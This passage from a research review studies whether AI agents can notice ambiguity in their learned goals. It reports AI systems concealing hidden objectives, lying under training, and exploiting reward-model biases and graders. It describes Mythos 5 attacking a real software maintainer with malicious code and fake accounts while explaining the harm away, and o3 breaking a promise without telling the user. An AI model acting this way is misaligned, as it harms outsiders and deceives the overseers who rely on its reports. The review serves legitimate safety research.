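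None of the practical methods was reliably good. None came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. The confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep-SVDD had done better with misplaced coins. However, the test levels generally differed from the training levels in difficulty or appearance, so an agent that asked for help usually needed more skill rather than a different goal.

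Danesh and colleagues also tried choosing thresholds without using the test levels. They trained a less capable copy of each agent, let it get help from the original on the training levels, and kept the threshold that worked best. This usually worked well, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions, where choosing the threshold on the test levels gave clearly better results. The method is even less suited to a misgeneralized goal, because if both copies have learned to go right, the original can help the weaker one jump better but will never correct its goal.

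The claim that the network does not represent the coin "at all" is therefore too strong. The coin's influence is probably weak and depends on the coin being in its usual surroundings, and little of it reaches the layer that Trinh and colleagues used. For a designer who wants to add an alarm to a finished agent, this may be just as bad as the network not representing the coin.

### A mentor who keeps control

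In the 2024 experiment, the expert helped for only one step at a time. In a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), which co-author Plaut summarises in his research agenda, the expert takes over for the rest of the episode once the agent asks for help. The researchers had high-stakes uses in mind, where an expert should take charge whenever there is substantial doubt.

They also changed the random baseline so that it decides once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The 2024 baseline, which had a fixed chance of asking at every step, became a separate method called Heuristic.

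| | Trinh and colleagues (2024) | Czempin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| After a request | The expert chooses one action | The mentor finishes the episode |
| Random baseline | Fixed chance at every step | One random choice at the start of the level |
| Highest action probability | Worse than the random baseline | One of the two best methods |
| Fixed chance at every step | Matched or beat every signal | The other of the two best methods |
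| Deep-SVDD | No better than the random baseline | No better than the random baseline |
| Ensemble | Not tested | No better than the random baseline |

The highest action probability did worse than random asking in 2024 but was one of the best signals in the follow-up. The improvement could come from the greater help each request provided, even if the agent was no better at noticing a misplaced coin. Suppose the agent has reached the wall and the coin is 30 steps behind it. In 2024, each request moved the agent one step left, after which the weak agent would usually head right again, so getting back to the coin would have taken about 30 requests almost in a row. In the follow-up, one request is enough because the mentor can walk all the way back. A signal that responds only at the wall therefore became much more useful, even if it still missed the coin on the way.

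Heuristic works for a similar reason, although it uses no information from the network. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of asking for help at each step. If it hits the coin after 50 steps, there is a 39% chance that it has already asked. If it misses the coin and is still in the level after 300 steps, the chance is 95%. The agent is therefore more likely to get help in levels that take unusually long, and in these it has often gone past the coin. Plaut compares this to a worker who hasn't solved a problem after a while and decides to ask someone.

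The ensemble and the Deep-SVDD detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of the level. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually design anomaly detectors to catch. Another problem with the ensemble is that every member can learn to go right.

These differences are all fairly small. The average returns Plaut plots range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the unaided agent already collected the coin in most levels and no method could improve on it by much. Plaut describes the methods as moderately successful at best.

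### A wrong goal that costs nothing

The main limitation of both experiments is that going to the wall is harmless. The agent loses time but can still get the coin afterwards. Plaut says Heuristic succeeds only because of this, and proposes a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

That change could reverse the ranking of the two best methods. In a level where the agent passes the coin at step 60 and reaches the wall at step 150, a signal that responds only at the wall would always come too late. With a 1% chance of asking per step, Heuristic would bring in the mentor before the wall in 78% of such levels, and before the agent passed the coin in 45%. But it would ask just as often in an ordinary level of the same length with the coin at the end, where the agent needs no help.

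## Do language models know and report what they were trained to pursue?

The CoinRun agent's network carried little usable information about a misplaced coin. A language model starts with much more, because by the time developers train it on a task, it has learned enough from text to describe both the intended goal and many of the proxies that might replace it. When Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, o3's honesty changed too, so the model evidently represented the grader's approval as separate from honesty.

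Language models therefore won't necessarily be limited by missing information, as the CoinRun agent was. But a model that can describe two goals may not know which one it learned in training, or may know and deny it.

An honest and accurate report of a model's learned goal would be useful even if the model never noticed any ambiguity, because people could compare that goal with the one they intended. If the CoinRun agent could state that it heads for the right-hand end, its designers would see the problem at once.

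### Doubt about an answer

Language models have some usable information about whether their answers are right. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports that the probabilities chat models give to multiple-choice answers are inaccurate but still help to predict which answers are correct. A calibrated model gets 80% of answers right when it gives them a probability of 80%. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to each answer in one batch and gets 85% of them right, and assigns 90% to each answer in another batch and gets 60% right. It is overconfident about both batches, but its designers could reduce errors by having it pass the second batch to a person.

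This kind of doubt does not extend to the goal itself. The multiple-choice model that had learned to pick option A by its position might give A a probability of 99% on a new question whose answer is C. Testing its calibration on more questions like those in training would not expose the problem, because A is always the correct answer to those questions. Improving its calibration on them would make the model more confident in its proxy, the option's position.

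The quitting experiment that Plaut describes, in which a prompt made models safer at little cost in helpfulness, has a similar limit. The method, as *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) sets it out, adds one item to the list of actions the agent can choose from. If H is the set of possible histories and A the set of ordinary actions, the policy becomes

π: H → A ∪ {quit}

Quitting ends the task immediately. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the results for both safety and helpfulness.

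Under this design, the policy that chooses every other action also decides whether to quit. A reminder that it can quit may be enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files because it misread a request, but if deleting them serves its learned goal, the reminder gives it no reason to stop.

### Acting on preferences before describing them

A model can learn to pursue something well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, observed this within a single training run. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters. "Gregor Samsa", for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. Each character has a hidden weight pᵢ for each attribute and prefers the product x with the higher value of

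U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. If Samsa's weights were −0.8 for noise, −0.2 for price, and zero for the rest, a machine with noise at 0.1 and price at 0.9 would score −0.26. One with noise at 0.9 and price at 0.1 would score −0.74, so he would choose the quieter, more expensive machine. The researchers drew the weights at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense.

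The model was trained only on the choices, not on the weights behind them or on describing its preferences. The researchers inferred the model's weights from its choices, and asked it in a separate conversation to state them as numbers. At an early checkpoint, the inferred weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the inferred ones. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

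For part of its training, the model competently followed preferences that it could not describe. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but not to report their preferences accurately. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of the preferences they followed.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on where the network stores the preferences, because the layers that put information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later checkpoint's behaviour responded to removals five to six layers earlier than the other's did. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, which forced it to store the preferences early. The model then described its preferences much better than it did when all its layers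 were trained.

Researchers measured how much each trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This test may eventually help overseers decide which self-reports to trust, but these group averages don't show how often it would misjudge an individual model.

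Even an accurate report of this kind would not reveal that training had been ambiguous. Suppose the quieter washing machine was also the cheaper one in every training example. The model might have learned to care only about price, and it could report this truthfully without indicating that caring about noise would have fit the examples equally well. Designers who wanted quiet machines could still learn from the report that the model had a different goal.

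*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simpler example of a model describing itself without being specifically trained to do so. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to respond to each of 500 prompts with a randomly assigned word, and it could then answer questions about which word it would produce. They made this easier by restricting its output to the 50 possible words, and a habit of producing a certain word is much simpler than a goal.

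### Adapters that bring out self-knowledge

If a model has information about its trained behaviour but does not normally report it, a little more training might get it to do so. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked, and attached it to models that had not been used to train it.

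An adapter that made only the simplest kind of change to one layer of a smaller model worked 69% as well as the full version. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adapters mostly bring out knowledge the model already has. That seems plausible, but an adapter trained on hundreds of labelled examples might also learn to decode traces of training that the model never uses.

One of their tests is closer to the problem of a misgeneralized goal. For two behaviours, they compared adding the behaviour after training the adapter with having it in the original model from the start. The model reported the behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when it was added afterwards, but only 8% to 10% of the time when it was there from the start. A proxy goal from a model's main training would also be there from the start, so it would probably be harder for an adapter to bring out than a recently added behaviour.

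### Models that don't know their goal is wrong

If the preferences in the washing-machine experiment had been harmful, the early checkpoint might have been an "unknowingly misaligned" AI. In a stricter sense, the term means an AI that is less able than its human overseers to predict that it will behave very badly and what goal it will then pursue. The AI might be unable to anticipate the situations it will meet or how it will behave in them. Its tendencies might also change after certain experiences.

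One rough estimate gives this a probability of 4.5%, assuming that some near-future AIs are misaligned:

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045

The 0.25 is the probability that the AI is poor at introspection, the 0.30 that it has not worked out its goal by reflecting on its behaviour, and the 0.60 that people have learned more about its goal through research than it knows.

These are guesses, and the result depends heavily on whether the conditions are related. An AI that is poor at introspection may also be poor at reflection. If that raised the 0.30 factor to 0.60, the result would double to 9%. The last factor also excludes cases in which neither the AI nor its overseers understand its goal. The product of the first two factors, 7.5%, is more relevant to whether an AI could warn anyone.

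An AI could cause harm before it discovered its goal. It could do so without planning to, as a CoinRun agent would if going to the wall were dangerous. An AI that merely suspects it will later want something else might also start gathering resources now to keep its options open. An AI that is poor at introspection could still be excellent at hacking or persuasion.

People might more easily catch an AI pursuing the wrong goal if it doesn't know what its goal is, since it would have less reason to hide. However, questioning it or searching its network for knowledge of wrongdoing would find little. Telling the AI about its goal could make questioning more useful, but could also help it pursue that goal more consistently.

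### Training a model to confess

Even if a model knows its objective, its overseers need it to report that objective honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to train this kind of honesty using ordinary factual questions. They wrote 385 questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two examples for each, one in which the model answered correctly and then confirmed that its answer was true, and one in which it gave a false answer and then admitted this when asked.

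They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive. Its instructions told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a hidden objective, and measured the result with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's confessions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that it admits to. The original model admitted to none, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on average and almost never confessed falsely. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

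The success depended on training the model to report what it believed. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained it to confirm the correct answers and retract its own, but much of it returned when they trained the model to confirm the answers it believed. This kind of training can therefore help only if the model has an accurate belief about its objective.

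In these experiments, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, and the model reported it whether or not it had managed to carry it out. A learned goal isn't written anywhere the model can read it, and Li and colleagues caution that their results might not apply to objectives that come from training. The confession training didn't make the model less likely to pursue the secret objective. It did make the model less likely to follow its developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's. This drop in compliance, from 72% to 61%, may account for some of the confessions.

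### Confessions about a trained objective

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a contrasting result from a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. When questioned, the model denied at least eight true descriptions of its objective or training and confirmed only a few. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective but "no" to a secret one. It also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which was not part of its training.

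The unmodified Llama model erred in the opposite direction, giving false confessions on at least four of 22 questions, including the one about having a hidden objective. An overseer who asked only that question would have received the same answer from both models.

The researchers had trained the modified model to hide its objective, so its denials don't prove that it was unaware of that objective. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to what appears to be the same model and asked it 100 general questions. It reported 16 of its 52 trained biases, compared with two without the adapter, so it could describe some of what it had been hiding. But it never stated the objective behind all the biases, which was to score highly with reward models. The model may have known its habits without knowing what they had in common, or the adapter may have been bad at bringing out a general objective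 because it was trained only on descriptions of single behaviours.

The adapter also produces many false confessions. In a test on two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of their answers described such behaviour, as did 15.8% of answers from comparison models with other hidden behaviours. One such confession would therefore only about double the odds that a model was deliberately underperforming.

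Newer models may report on themselves more reliably. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models about four behaviours they did not have, with 40 questions on each. Llama said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models from 2026 did so at most 2.5% of the time. Llama's contradictory answers are therefore poor evidence of what current models know about themselves.

The researchers also trained Qwen models to lie about beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. One had learned that the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that it should use feminine forms and did so. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer, then denied knowing, as it had been trained to do.

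This kind of lie was hard to detect without reading the model's reasoning. The researchers tested three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, and scored each on the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so chance is 0.50. The detectors typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had help because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

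### A separate observer inside the model

Instead of asking a model to confess, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives it a second role, called the observer, that answers questions about the assistant. The observer and the assistant share the same weights, but training rewards the observer only for accuracy. The researchers trained it on Qwen3.6-27B with several kinds of questions:

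- Before the assistant responds, the observer predicts what it will do. Samples of the assistant's actual responses supply the correct answer.
- After a response, the observer explains it. The researchers secretly give the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to infer the trait without seeing the instruction.
- In a later stage, the observer predicts how a change to the prompt would alter the assistant's behaviour. It gives a probability, and training rewards it for being close to the actual frequency.

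The researchers tested it on problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Their measure, which EleutherAI also used for its anomaly detectors, is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect performance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
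| More capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Tool that translates activations into text | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps, because the larger models saw the same training examples and did much worse. The training also improved the assistant's own answers about its behaviour, from 0.776 to 0.892, for unclear reasons.

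Training an observer partly addresses the objection that training never rewards an agent for flagging a wrong goal, because the observer is rewarded for predicting behaviour accurately, whether or not the behaviour is good. Its ability to answer hypothetical questions could be especially useful for goal ambiguity. Overseers could ask the observer what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere else, before the agent reached such a level.

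However, the main tests used existing transcripts, and none involved a hidden objective added through further training. The programming test had only 40 examples. The observer could also inherit problems from the assistant, since the two share weights. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because doing so might teach the assistant to evade the observer.

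### Judging an act harmful and continuing anyway

A model can give an accurate answer about its behaviour without that answer affecting what it does next. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, treating the maintainer as a simulated character.

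In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue its task, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

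After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. A direct order affected the model's behavior much more than facts that let it conclude, when asked, that the attack was wrong.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The wording of the question made some difference. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

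This may be partly because a direct question makes the model consider something it would otherwise ignore. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also tended to explain away the evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the goal of finishing the task, though their evidence for that motive is indirect.

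If they are right, the incident resembles goal misgeneralization. "Finish the task" and "finish the task without harming outsiders" would lead to the same actions in any training task where harming outsiders did not help. Mythos 5 could describe the difference between these goals when asked, but it did not act on that knowledge.

Overseers could try to use that knowledge by pausing an agent before a risky action, questioning a separate copy of it, and blocking the action if the copy answers that it would cause harm. In the edited replays, this check would have stopped many of the attacks. It probably would not have stopped the original attack, because without the added evidence Mythos 5 usually failed to recognise the harm even when asked. Its answers also became less accurate as it got further into the task.

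Later Anthropic models attacked much less often. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals and how much from recognising the test.

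## Testing with deliberately underspecified objectives

The Mythos 5 incident is hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which goals the model's training had left open. In an experiment, researchers can settle that in advance:

1. Choose two goals, such as "get the coin" and "go right".
2. Train the system only in situations where both goals call for the same behaviour.
3. Test it in situations where they call for different behaviour.
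4. Record whether the system flags the conflict before it acts on either goal.

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization follow the first three steps and then record which goal the agent pursues. The agents usually have no way to ask for help, so these experiments don't measure whether an agent detects the ambiguity, though they show what a test of detection would have to control for.

### Mazes, keys and chests

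Langosco and colleagues built several more tests from the same collection of games as CoinRun. In one, a mouse learned to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents became at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but the agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

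The training mazes for those agents contained enough evidence to show that the corner was not the goal. A test of whether an agent can detect ambiguity needs goals that coincide completely in training. Otherwise, it will confuse cases where the evidence was ambiguous with cases where the agent failed to use clear evidence.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

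The goals in this game did not coincide completely either, since only chests earned a reward. But the game would suit a test of detection, because its objects are all familiar and the moment of conflict is easy to identify. In a level with three chests and six keys, picking up a key makes sense under either goal until the agent has one for every closed chest. After that, another key doesn't help it open chests, so this is when the agent should ask. The drawback, as in CoinRun, is that asking too late does little harm, since extra keys waste only time and the agent can still open every chest.

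### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which the red line was in the way. The agent's choices seemed to depend more on colour than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to investigate why the agent had preferred the gem to the line (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, but the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

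They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

They attribute this to the way a computer represents yellow, as a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones, and training gives it no reason to favour either. An agent that relies on the red values can hardly see a green line, so it goes to the gem. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between them. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

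The researchers set up a conflict between colour and shape, but many agents in effect chose between red and green. If an agent that relies on red doesn't ask for help when it meets a green line and a yellow gem, it has failed to flag the ambiguity. But this may be because it can't see the line, rather than because it is confident about colour. The result also depends on the type of agent. Brown and Young found that their maze agents generally went by shape more than colour.

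The effect of the seed makes this a promising test for ensembles. If each agent were equally likely to prefer either object, five agents would all agree only about 6% of the time. But some differences are much rarer. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Five agents picked at random from that group would include it about 1% of the time.

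### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can separate two goals in a language model by changing what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues did this with o3 to find out whether it followed its grader or the people it was supposed to serve. In early trials, they taught models only what one party wanted, and the models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. So they switched to documents in which two parties wanted opposite things.

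Most of their tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers single quotes and the developer prefers double, and another copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies used single quotes, the measure is

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The logarithms make results comparable when a share is close to 0 or 1. On this scale, the late checkpoint's promise-breaking rates of 87% and 9% give a gap of 4.2, and the earlier checkpoint's rates of 40% and 24% give a gap of 0.7.

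The researchers repeated the style tests at four points in o3's training, with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law as alternatives to the grader. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the three alternatives changed little.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The measure usually identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

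The method measures which goal a model acts on, and a model can notice a conflict between goals without mentioning it. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and broke its promise without telling the user. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

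A small change would make the experiment a test of detection. The model could be allowed to ask whose preference applies, and a third copy could learn that the grader and leadership agree. A model that detects the conflict should ask more often when they disagree. Detecting this conflict would still be easier than detecting ambiguity in a learned goal, because the documents state both preferences. If a model didn't ask, the reason would also be unclear, since the models did not always recall the documents during a task.

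### Vague requests

Researchers have tested language-model agents much more thoroughly on vague instructions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) presents data-science tasks edited to make them ambiguous. In one original task, the agent has to predict a column called "count" in bicycle-hire data. In the edited version, that column is called "val_1", a second column called "val_2" contains equally plausible numbers, and the agent is told to predict "value".

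When the researchers did not invite questions, five models built a working system for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of such tasks. The models flagged the choice in their final answers at most 4% of the time, even when their intermediate work showed they had noticed it. When they could ask one question first, they chose the right column in 71% to 96% of tasks.

How well the models judged when to ask depended on the prompt and on what information was missing. Under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the tasks with two possible columns and in none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4 never asked under that prompt when the scoring method for the predictions was missing. A more permissive prompt led models to ask questions on clear tasks too, often about style.

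Some gaps in a task's instructions become apparent only after an agent starts work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. Given three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Its questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 11% when it could read the task description but not explore the database.

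The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions, rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This transfer supports the case for training agents to ask. However, both subjects had the same three types of gap (missing, ambiguous and contradictory information), so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would ask about a type it had never trained on.

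Agents seem to ask more readily when they are stuck than when they can carry on and do something wrong. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out 20,160 runs in which agents received either full instructions or instructions with one part unclear or missing. They did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated the effect of answering by substituting each agent's results on the fully specified task whenever it had asked.

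When the goal was missing, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the limits on the agent's actions were missing, answers would have raised it only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents completed 77.5% of those tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the unstated limits in 95% of runs. No agent could have known about some of these limits, but even when the instructions mentioned the limits unclearly, answers would have added only about 3 percentage points. An agent with a misgeneralized goal is in a similar position, because nothing prevents it from finishing the task as it understands it.

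Models also make choices that they leave out when asked to list what is unclear. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) compared two ways of finding ambiguities in requests to a database. In one, the model listed everything unclear in the request. In the other, it wrote ten different queries for the same request and looked for differences between them. Listing found vague words, while comparing queries found choices the model had made without stating them, such as how to treat missing values. On three models with public weights, the two methods together found at least 6 percentage points more of the known ambiguities than either did alone.

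Comparing several outputs from one model is like comparing the members of an ensemble, and it can fail for a similar reason. If a model has firmly learned one goal, all its outputs may reflect that goal. Liu and Erdelt had to ask for different interpretations and increase the randomness of the model's output, because at low randomness the ten queries were nearly identical.

### Clear instructions and ambiguous goals

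An agent could do well on all these benchmarks and still fail to notice ambiguity in its learned goal. Suppose developers train a data-science agent on thousands of tables, and the instruction always names the column to predict, which is always the last one. "Predict the named column" and "predict the last column" then earn the same reward. Later, the agent receives a table in which the named column is in the middle. The instruction is clear, so an agent that checks for vague wording has nothing to ask about, and it will predict the last column if that is what it learned to do.

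An instruction can also be vague when the learned goal is clear. Suppose another agent was trained on tables with the columns in random order, so only "predict the named column" fitted its training. If a user asks it to predict "value" and two columns match, it has a good reason to ask which one the user means, because the answer will help it pursue the goal it already has. The agent that learned to predict the last column has no such reason, since it already knows which column is last.

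An agent can see that two columns in a table match, but it can't see a coincidence in its past training. If it were shown a sample of its own training tasks, it could look for different rules that fit all of them and check whether those rules disagree about the new table. This would turn goal ambiguity into ambiguity in a text, which language models are better equipped to find. The agent might interpret the examples in line with the goal it has already learned, so it would be safer to have a separate model do the same check.

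Benchmarks of vague requests would also provide evidence about learned goals if the skill they test transfers. Researchers could check this by training agents to ask about vague requests and then giving them the table with the moved column. It would be evidence of transfer if these agents asked about that table more often than agents without this training, but did not ask more often about equally unusual tables where the two rules agree. None of the benchmarks above includes this comparison.

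### A test of the dispute

A test of whether agents can detect ambiguity in their own goals should have several features that the existing experiments lack or have only in part:

- Acting on the proxy goal causes lasting harm, unlike going to the wall in CoinRun.
- The goals split at a known moment, as they do when the agent has a key for every closed chest. Researchers can then check whether the request came before the harmful action.
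- Some test situations look new although the goals agree, and others look familiar although the goals conflict.
- All methods ask equally often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they tell vague instructions from clear ones.
- The test includes kinds of ambiguity that the agent never practised asking about. For example, it might practise on conflicts over position and colour and then face one over quantity.
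- Researchers train many agents with different seeds and test those that learned the intended goal as well as those that did not. Both groups had the same ambiguous training, so a good detector should flag the conflict in both.

The choice of test situations can determine whether the result means anything. Suppose a test has 1,000 episodes, and in most of them novelty and conflict go together, as they did when the maze agent had to choose between two objects it had never seen. A novelty detector asks for clarification in 95% of the episodes that look new and 5% of those that look familiar. A true ambiguity detector makes the right decision in 77% of episodes of each type.

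| Type of episode | Number | Should the agent ask? | Requests from novelty detector | Requests from ambiguity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar, goals agree | 400 | No | 20 | 92 |
| Looks new, goals agree (control) | 100 | No | 95 | 23 |
| Looks familiar, goals conflict (control) | 100 | Yes | 5 | 77 |
| Looks new, goals conflict | 400 | Yes | 380 | 308 |
| All requests | | | 500 | 500 |
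| All correct decisions | | | 770 | 770 |

Each detector triggers a question 500 times and is right 77% of the time. But in the 200 control episodes, the novelty detector is right only 10 times and the ambiguity detector 154 times. If all four types of episode count equally, the novelty detector scores 50%, no better than asking at random, while the ambiguity detector still scores 77%.

Episodes that look familiar but contain a conflict between goals would be the most informative about the dispute. If the objection is right, an ordinary policy that requests help when its confidence is low will do so no more often in these episodes than in familiar ones where the goals agree. If learning to ask generalises, an agent that has practised on other kinds of ambiguity will ask more often when there is a conflict. Models trained to disagree should also produce more requests in these episodes, if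 their unlabelled data included similar episodes.

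## What evidence would show that detection works in more capable systems

A test with those features would measure how well today's agents notice a conflict between goals. Developers also have to decide whether to rely on the same safeguard in a model they have not trained yet. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the safety lab has made evaluations its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The lab now mainly studies how behaviour changes with trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

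### What it means for detection to scale

A detector misses when the system meets a situation where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions, and acts on the proxy before anyone raises an alarm. Detection scales if the miss rate stays low as systems become more capable. The rate has to be measured on kinds of ambiguity that were absent from training, because designers can usually remove the kinds they know about. The agent also has to ask no more questions than people can answer, since an agent that asks at every step never misses.

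A constant miss rate may not be good enough. If an old and a new model both miss 1% of distinguishing situations, but the new one meets ten times as many, it will act on the wrong goal ten times as often. It may also do more damage each time.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a detector catches the conflict in every one of 300 independent trials. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of catching all 300 would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.01. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, but only for ambiguities like the ones they tested.

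Three hundred CoinRun levels with the coin in different places are 300 trials of a single kind of ambiguity. A detector might catch every instance of one kind and miss every instance of another. In that case the sample size that matters is the number of kinds:

| Kinds of ambiguity tested, with no misses | Share of all kinds the detector could still miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
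| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even these limits hold only if the testers drew the kinds at random from all those the system will meet, and nobody has a full list to draw from. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar problem with lie detectors. To test one properly, researchers need a model that says one thing and believes another, but proving what the model believes is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test only on lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Testers of ambiguity detectors can likewise include only the ambiguities they can recognise. Having one team invent the ambiguities in secret while another builds the detector would help, but both teams could still overlook the same things.

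### False alarms

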